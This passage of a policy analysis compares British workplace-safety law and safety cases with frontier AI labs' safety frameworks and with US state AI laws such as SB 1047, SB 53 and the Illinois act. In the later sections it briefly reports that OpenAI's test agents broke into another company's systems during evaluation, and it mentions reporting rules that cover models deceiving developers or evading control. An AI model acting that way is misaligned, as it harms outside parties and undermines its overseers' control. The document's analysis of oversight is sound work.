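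British workplace law reversed the burden of proof much earlier. In Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless that was not reasonably practicable, and the Board argued that supporting every road in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that the Board should have weighed the risk on the particular road against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The Board was liable unless it proved that the expense and effort were in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and it had not done so.

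The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended this test to almost every employer, requiring them to ensure the safety of their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, an employer facing prosecution has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In R v. Chargot (2008), which followed the death of a worker whose dumper truck overturned, the House of Lords held that prosecutors do not have to identify the missing precaution. Once they show that the work exposed people to a material risk, the employer has to justify what it did.

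The gross disproportion test requires more than Hand's formula does. In the earlier example, a safety system averted an expected $8 million of damage a year. Under Hand's formula, a company could reject the system if it cost $20 million a year. A British employer probably could not, because that is only two and a half times the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, gives the example of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, removing the risk for 25 years is worth about £9,300. The HSE multiplies this by ten and suggests that a company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. That is still a small sum for a disaster on this scale, and it depends on a probability estimate that may be badly wrong.

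A reversed burden matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. If two equally good experts disagree about measure x, as in the LabMD court's example, the side with the burden of proof loses. The company also has the records and staff needed to explain its decisions. The sellers in the J&J case litigated for years to get such evidence.

The objection is that a company can be punished without proof that it did anything wrong. In R v. Davies (2002), England's Court of Appeal held that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the offence carried a fine and not a prison sentence. Parliament has since made prison possible, which weakens that part of the reasoning. The European Commission, by contrast, argued that the British test was too lenient and that employers should be liable for almost any accident at work, but it lost in the Court of Justice in 2007.

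### Codes with legal weight

Reversing the burden of proof still doesn't specify what an employer must do in practice. In Britain, approved codes of practice give that detail. The HSE issues them with a minister's consent after consulting the people affected. One code, for example, covers the control of legionella bacteria in water systems. Breaking a code is not an offence. But if prosecutors show that an employer did not follow a relevant part of it, section 17 of the 1974 Act requires the court to find a breach of the law unless the employer complied in some other way. The HSE tells employers that following a code is enough on the matters it covers.

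This gives a code much more force than industry standards have in American negligence cases, but companies can still use a better method if they can defend it. The GDPR gives approved codes of conduct a weaker role, since an organisation may use them only as one element in showing that it complied.

American chemical safety law relies on codes that the regulator did not write. Since 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required companies with large quantities of hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The company chooses the applicable code, often one from an engineering society or trade association. The OSHA standard resembles the lowest of the three German levels, accepted practice, and has the same weakness.

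Companies and OSHA have also argued about how binding the codes are. Many codes use both "should" and "shall". In 2015, OSHA told its inspectors that a company that departed from a "should" provision ought to document that its alternative was at least as protective. Trade groups challenged the guidance in court, and OSHA replaced it with a softer version the following year.

A 2018 Ohio law gives companies that suffer a data breach a defence against tort claims that they lacked reasonable security. To qualify, a company must have maintained and followed a written programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The law names several, including those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the ISO 27000 family. When a framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version. The safe harbour is voluntary, and the law expressly creates no minimum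 standard for companies that don't use it.

The company has to prove that it qualifies, and experts could have the same argument over "reasonably conforms" that the law was meant to avoid. Some frameworks list specific controls, while others mostly describe a process for choosing them, so two companies could both qualify with very different levels of protection. Even so, whether a company followed a published document is a narrower question than whether its security was reasonable in general.

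### Safety cases

Codes work less well for complex installations that each have their own hazards. British regulators ask the operators of such sites for a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the installation is safe enough to operate. The approach developed in the nuclear industry, and from 1984 operators of major chemical sites on land had to submit similar reports. It spread to the oil industry after the worst offshore disaster in history.

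On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. An official inspector had visited the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspection superficial and thought detailed regulations had encouraged companies to comply with the wording without thinking about the dangers of their own operations. His 1990 report recommended safety cases, and regulations requiring them followed in 1992.

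An operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show that it has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. It must also describe its management system and its arrangements for audits. It may not operate the installation until the regulator has accepted the case. Independent specialists check the equipment most critical to safety.

The operator must then follow the procedures in its own safety case. Failing to do so is an offence unless the operator has a defence, such as proving that following them would have been less safe in the circumstances. The regulator can therefore begin by comparing what the operator wrote with what it did, which is easier than judging whether it was reasonable.

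A safety case depends on the quality of the thinking behind it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They also left many of the hazards it listed unresolved. The reviewers accepted the document, although a competent and sceptical reader might have noticed these unresolved hazards.

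### Evidence on safety

Britain's workplaces have become far safer under the 1974 Act. Accidents killed 651 employees in 1974, compared with 124 workers in 2024/25, even though the later figure includes the self-employed. The decline is not all due to the Act, because many jobs moved from mines and factories to offices over the same period, and machinery and medical care improved.

The offshore record is also encouraging but hard to interpret. British waters have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988. But if such disasters still happened once every 25 years on average, a gap this long would have about a one-in-five chance of occurring. Smaller failures are more informative because there are more of them. Between 2004 and 2007, the HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found poorly maintained equipment on many of them, although all were supposed to have accepted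 safety cases. In the United States, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, thirteen years after OSHA's chemical safety standard came into force.

There is less evidence for data security. To support its new orders, the FTC cited a study, quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson, in which companies were 35% less likely to suffer a breach if their head of security belonged to top management and had access to the board. That is a correlation, and companies that promote their security chiefs probably take security more seriously in other ways too. Nobody seems to have shown that Ohio's safe harbour reduced breaches. Comparing Ohio with other states would be difficult because many companies operate nationally and some breaches never come to light.

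The best evidence on enforcement comes from a study of workplace safety inspections in California. The state's safety agency had chosen some high-risk workplaces for inspection at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26% more, with no detectable loss of jobs. Both groups had the same legal duties throughout, so the improvement came from the inspections.

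## What do the labs' safety frameworks commit them to?

Safety frameworks commit developers fairly firmly to procedures, such as publishing reports and naming who makes decisions, but are much looser about when a company must hold back a dangerous model. Clauses on stopping work usually depend on the company's own judgment of its models, safeguards or competitors.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

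Until February 2026, the central promise of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The company would pause if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

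Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that promise with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever other companies do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, 3.4 (2026), has been in force since 8 July. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

Biological and chemical weapons show the difference between the lists. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters (called classifiers) that detect dangerous requests and answers, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The standard on the industry-wide list is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too,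 but does not guarantee it.

The policy requires Anthropic to delay its work in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
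- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions match theirs, "as far as we can tell based on our best efforts".

Neither situation covers a careless competitor close behind. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although it "would strongly consider" a pause. If it thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish its reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, but if the comparison with competitors plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

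The second situation uses an outward-facing standard, which compares a company with its peers, and Anthropic would have trouble applying it. The judge in the Alexion case could not compare the company directly with its rivals, even with the many internal documents presented at trial. Anthropic would know much less about its competitors' safeguards, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

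### A threshold with a number in it

The threshold for automated research is the most precise part of the policy, but it is still hard to apply. A company crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A company also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years' usual progress happens in one, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by about 81.

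METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed this threshold by 15 July 2026. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

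On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current ones. The policy allows this because it covers doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". This makes sense for safety because a company that waits for proof of faster progress may act too late. But outsiders then have to judge a forecast, and Zinner notes that Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private.

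It is also unclear what the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. The policy lists plans for this point, including ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of AI development. But the filing does not identify a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic had judged the day before that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Even if a model that met the threshold were imminent, the first duty to delay would apply only if there were clear evidence that no competitor was close.

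### What Anthropic changed, and why

Earlier versions of the policy were easier to check. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several lapses from its first year under the policy (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexibility.

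Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests to six months. It also dropped several specific requirements, including one to spend 1% of a model's computing power on drawing out its abilities in tests. Anthropic explained that the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving their methods. That is plausible, and the three-day delay probably endangered nobody. But anyone who knew the test dates could have spotted the delay, while only an expert can judge whether a company has tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities.

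Later versions loosened some commitments and added others. Version 2.2 stopped requiring security against sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. Version 3.0 dropped the general promise to pause, but introduced regular risk reports and a public "roadmap" of safety goals. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to request outside reviews. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, because the company wanted to restrict sensitive information as it grew.

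The roadmap goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade itself on them publicly. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match or beat outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. A dated goal with a stated comparison is much easier to assess than a promise of "appropriate" testing, even when the company assesses itself.

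### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, set a fixed limit. OpenAI said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported when the company removed the limit. The limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards reduced the risk to medium or lower.

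Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) ties safeguards to two levels of capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, whose decisions the board can overrule.

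OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk as stronger. The AI Lab Watch newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially for models with harmful aims of their own. It objected that OpenAI had not specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair for the word "sufficiently", but it applies less to the promise to halt development, which is firm once OpenAI has decided that a model is Critical.

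Version 2 also lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to the news story *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI commits to first confirming that the risks have really changed, acknowledging the adjustment publicly, and satisfying itself that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. An outsider could check at least the public acknowledgement.

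On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which until then had been hypothetical. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework, but Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had begun to rewrite it. The breach was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a model evaluation.

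OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, shows where the rewrite may lead. OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those for offshore platforms. The main check would then come earlier, since High models currently need safeguards only before deployment. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and it was still working on a framework to put the practice into effect when the paper was published.

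OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, so anyone checking OpenAI's commitments has to read both.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers published their main frameworks in 2025 and may have revised them since. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels". If a model reaches one, the company releases it only after an internal governance body accepts the case that it is safe. Under version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, the company's response "may" include putting development or deployment on hold if the available safeguards might not be enough. Google also warned in that version that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Version 3.0,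 from September 2025, added harmful manipulation to the risks covered and extended the safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from February 2025, is blunter. Meta will not release a model at its "high" risk level and will stop developing one at its "critical" level, unless it can reduce the risk. But a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already made the same scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it. A company can therefore use a definition to make its commitments depend on competitors' conduct, without a separate clause about competitors.

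xAI's framework of August 2025 is unusual because it contains numbers. To release a model, xAI requires it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone who can run the tests can check these limits. Whether they are strict enough is another matter, since a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass.

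### Firm, conditional and discretionary commitments

These promises fall into three groups. Firm commitments apply in all circumstances, conditional commitments apply only if a certain condition is met, and discretionary clauses let the company decide whether to act.

| Type | Commitment | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | The publication dates |
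| Firm | Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the unredacted report | Records of who received it |
| Conditional | OpenAI puts safeguards in place before it deploys a High model | Test results, and a view on what "sufficiently minimize" requires |
| Conditional | Anthropic delays a highly capable model if it has a clear lead | Evidence about unreleased models at Anthropic and its competitors |
| Discretionary | OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a competitor's release | The public acknowledgement, and OpenAI's analysis of the risk |
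| Discretionary | Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases | Records showing that it considered one |

Conditions are normal in contracts and statutes and do not make a promise weak, but under the frameworks the company making the promise usually decides whether the condition is met. In the UNIDROIT example, a seller who could decide freely whether to sell owed nothing. The developers have kept less discretion than that seller because they have described what should trigger their duties, but outsiders often can't see the evidence of whether a trigger has been met.

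Some firmly worded commitments also require less than they first appear to. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a risk report, it promises to keep its practice in line with the description "or" to report noteworthy deviations. It can therefore weaken the safeguard without breaking this promise if it discloses the change. If the change is lasting, Anthropic says only that it "should make a strong attempt" to stop it from significantly increasing risk.

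### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of the texts, scoring twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk against competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry if each company points to the others. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified.

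Some commitments became weaker or less specific in later versions. Stelling and colleagues don't assume that every such change was wrong, but they point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat if a company doesn't publish a list of its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes such a list, so readers can at least assess the reasons it gives.

The scores measure only what companies have written. A company might take precautions that its framework doesn't mention, or fail to take ones that it promises. The criteria mostly reward the presence of a commitment, not its quality, and scoring them takes subjective judgment. The 54% figure needs particular care because it uses the highest of twelve scores on each criterion, which also selects for generous scoring. It is evidence that companies could copy one another's commitments, but it doesn't measure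 precisely how far they could improve.

The scores are also dated. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy it replaced in February 2026, and it has revised the new policy four times. The new policy might lose marks for dropping the promise to pause and gain some for its risk reports and outside reviews, so it is hard to guess whether the total would rise or fall.

### The case for keeping discretion

Developers give two main reasons for keeping their commitments flexible. The first is that the science is immature. Anthropic argues that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It found that lists of required controls for future models were "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. The experience with the three-month deadline gives Anthropic's reasoning some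 support, and German judges accepted similar reasoning about nuclear reactors in the Kalkar case.

Scientific uncertainty does not justify every vague clause, though. A company can name the person who can stop a release, publish its reasons for a change or have internal auditors check its work without any new science. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. In Stelling and colleagues' results, the best available score was 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, and the median company scored about 20% on both. Scientific uncertainty may explain much of why the best available score for risk analysis is so low, but it cannot explain why most companies score so far below the best available on governance.

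The other reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and total risk might rise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he does want the industry to slow down.

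The argument assumes that competitors would carry on at the same speed and that the careful company's presence makes the others safer. Both claims are hard to verify, and a company with billions of dollars at stake has an interest in believing them. As evidence for the second, Amodei says that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices once job candidates start choosing employers because of them. If that is true, other companies might also copy a unilateral pause. A defender of the argument could reply that companies will copy cheap practices but not an expensive pause, which is plausible but untested.

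On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It also limited employees' use of the model, and Amodei said that the delay could continue if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The announcement is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost to hold back a model. But Anthropic chose the standard, judged that its filters fell short and will decide when they meet it, so nobody can infer from this case what it would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

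If competition is the obstacle, the natural remedy is an obligation that binds every developer. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion in its policy, where it recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

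## Which AI laws require reasonable care?

Very few AI laws require frontier developers to take reasonable care. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law under which the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers decide how demanding the framework is. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to assess and mitigate severe risks whether or not they have promised to. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required reasonable care directly, but the governor vetoed it.

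### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Until August 2024, the bill would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such a harm. The draft said this did not mean certainty. Amendments that month replaced this requirement with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk.

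The new wording made compliance depend on how the developer behaved rather than on how strong the evidence about the model was. Suppose a developer runs every test that experts recommend and still cannot tell whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Under the old wording, the developer could not go ahead, because it would have no assurance to give. Under the new wording, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would go ahead without a clear answer.

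The court might well decide that it would not. Under Learned Hand's formula, even a small chance of a pandemic justifies an expensive delay. The amendment would probably have mattered more for less extreme harms, where a reasonable developer might accept some uncertainty.

The final version of SB 1047 would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed it. This duty did not depend on effort, so a developer that had taken every sensible precaution would still have had to keep such a model off the market.

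Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, specific enough for an outsider to check easily whether the developer had followed it. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would then have considered:

- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models
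- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks

SB 1047 made all four considerations "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could therefore have lost despite following a weak protocol, or won despite departing from a strict one. American courts already treat industry custom in much the same way, but they disagree about how to treat a company's internal rules. The bill would have settled that question for these protocols in California.

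The third consideration is an outward-facing standard. It would have been easier to apply than the one in the Alexion case, because every covered developer would have had to publish its protocol, with redactions. Judges could at least have compared the protocols, though they would not have had evidence of how well each company followed its own.

California's attorney general would have enforced the bill. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a developer to stop.

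Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its scope, not to its reasonable care standard. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large ones.

### What SB 53 requires

A year later, Newsom signed a much narrower bill from Wiener, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. It places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

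The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

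SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with, and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, internal governance, and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no minimum for any of them. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably set a capability threshold that none of its models would reach for years, and still comply with the law by describing that threshold accurately.

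Developers also have to keep the public and the state informed:

| What the developer must disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| A material change to the framework, with a justification | The public | Within 30 days |
| A summary of its risk assessments for a new model | The public | By the time of release |
| A summary of risks from using its models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses |
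| A critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable public authority | Within 24 hours |

The justification for a change gives outsiders information that Stelling and colleagues found missing from many frameworks, but the law does not require the justification to be good.

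### Reasonable statements and reasonable precautions

SB 53 does use the word "reasonable" in one important place, an exception to its ban on false statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. A developer escapes the ban if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was "reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception late in the process, along with other changes that opponents had wanted.

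The exception protects a company only if it sincerely believed its statement and the statement was reasonable. Suppose a developer reports that a new model failed every test of its ability to help make weapons, but a software fault had spoiled the tests. If nobody could reasonably have spotted the fault, the exception protects the company. If an engineer had reported the fault and managers published the results without investigating, the managers may have sincerely believed what they wrote, but the statement was probably not reasonable.

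The exception therefore resembles negligence law, but it applies to what a company publishes about its models. A developer could have poor safeguards and still comply with this part of the law if it described them carefully.

A large developer can also face a penalty under SB 53 for failing to comply with its own framework. This is the closest the law comes to requiring care in how a company builds its models, though the company writes the requirements. Critics have already alleged violations, but how the duty applies to those allegations and to vague promises is a separate question from what the statute requires of every developer.

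Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which depend on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have to publish a framework. An earlier version of the bill had a $10 million maximum and would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed both before the final votes.

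In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature declares that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. These findings can help a judge interpret the law, but they create no duty. The mention of due care shows that legislators knew publication alone would not be enough.

SB 53 also leaves duties under other California laws in place. Under the state's general negligence rule, as summarised in a California Legislature analysis, people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Developers in California therefore already owe a duty of reasonable care, but usually nobody can sue until someone is hurt. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general enforce care earlier in some cases, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

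### The case for starting with publication

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it. AI changes so quickly that detailed requirements may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting to regulate leaves the public exposed. Developers have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a way to check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

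This is a reasonable argument against writing specific tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a duty of reasonable care, which leaves the details open and becomes more demanding as knowledge improves. A better objection to a general duty of care is that its requirements are uncertain until a court rules, and the first ruling might come after a catastrophe.

The approach also depends on the evidence reaching the government. In summer 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems, which the public learned because OpenAI disclosed it. A state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident apply only after a death, injury or catastrophe. The one category that covers a model deceiving its developer excludes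 deception during a test designed to provoke it.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought it would have required companies to take additional measures against a loss of control. Both had supported the bill, and nobody can know how it would have worked in practice, but its audits were due to start in 2026 and would have been under way by then.

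### Attempts to strengthen the California law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The monitoring duty would therefore cover one type of failure. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

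Newsom signed a related bill, SB 813, on 9 September. Under it, the state will recognise independent organisations that assess AI risks, but developers don't have to use them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). SB 1047 would have treated a developer's protocol in almost the same way.

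California has been more willing to require effort to prevent narrower harms. Under a bill Newsom signed that month, companies that build software to guide medical decisions must take "reasonable steps" against bias that they know about or could predict, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Colorado's broader 2024 law, as originally passed, required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

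Legislators promised a "comprehensive" package of new bills at a hearing on SB 53 in late October. Earlier that month, Anthropic had written to Newsom to argue, among other things, that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

The main proposal to amend SB 53 is AB 1, one of the new bills introduced on 7 December. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises it. AB 1 would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The state would place its own evaluators inside large developers, which the bill redefines as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The deadline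 for reporting an incident would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

AB 1 would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, for instance to contain an incident. Bauer-Kahan's summary lists no general duty of reasonable care, but evaluators working inside a company could judge whether its precautions were adequate, which is usually impossible from reading its framework alone. A separate package from California senators would temporarily ban self-improving AI, create safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The legislature had only just received these bills, so their terms may change substantially.

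### New York and Illinois

New York also began with a stronger bill. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of some models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. The ban applied if releasing the model would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to the prohibition in SB 1047.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten act drops the ban on releases, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also lost a requirement for outside audits during months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry, according to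 NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act closely mirrors the other two laws. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. The act takes effect in January 2027, but it does not require large developers to have a framework or an audit until January 2028.

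From then on, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with its own framework. This makes violations much more likely to be discovered, but it doesn't strengthen weak commitments. A developer with a strict framework could therefore fail its audit while a more careless competitor with a weaker framework passes.

The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to judge them. The analogy explains the law's approach well but also shows a weakness in it. An investor who reads about a risk can decline to buy the shares, but a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer, in which case the developer's disclosures would have given it no way to avoid the harm.

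Other states may follow the same model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. If so, American law would require frameworks fairly uniformly but still leave their quality largely to the companies, the market and negligence lawsuits.

### The EU AI Act

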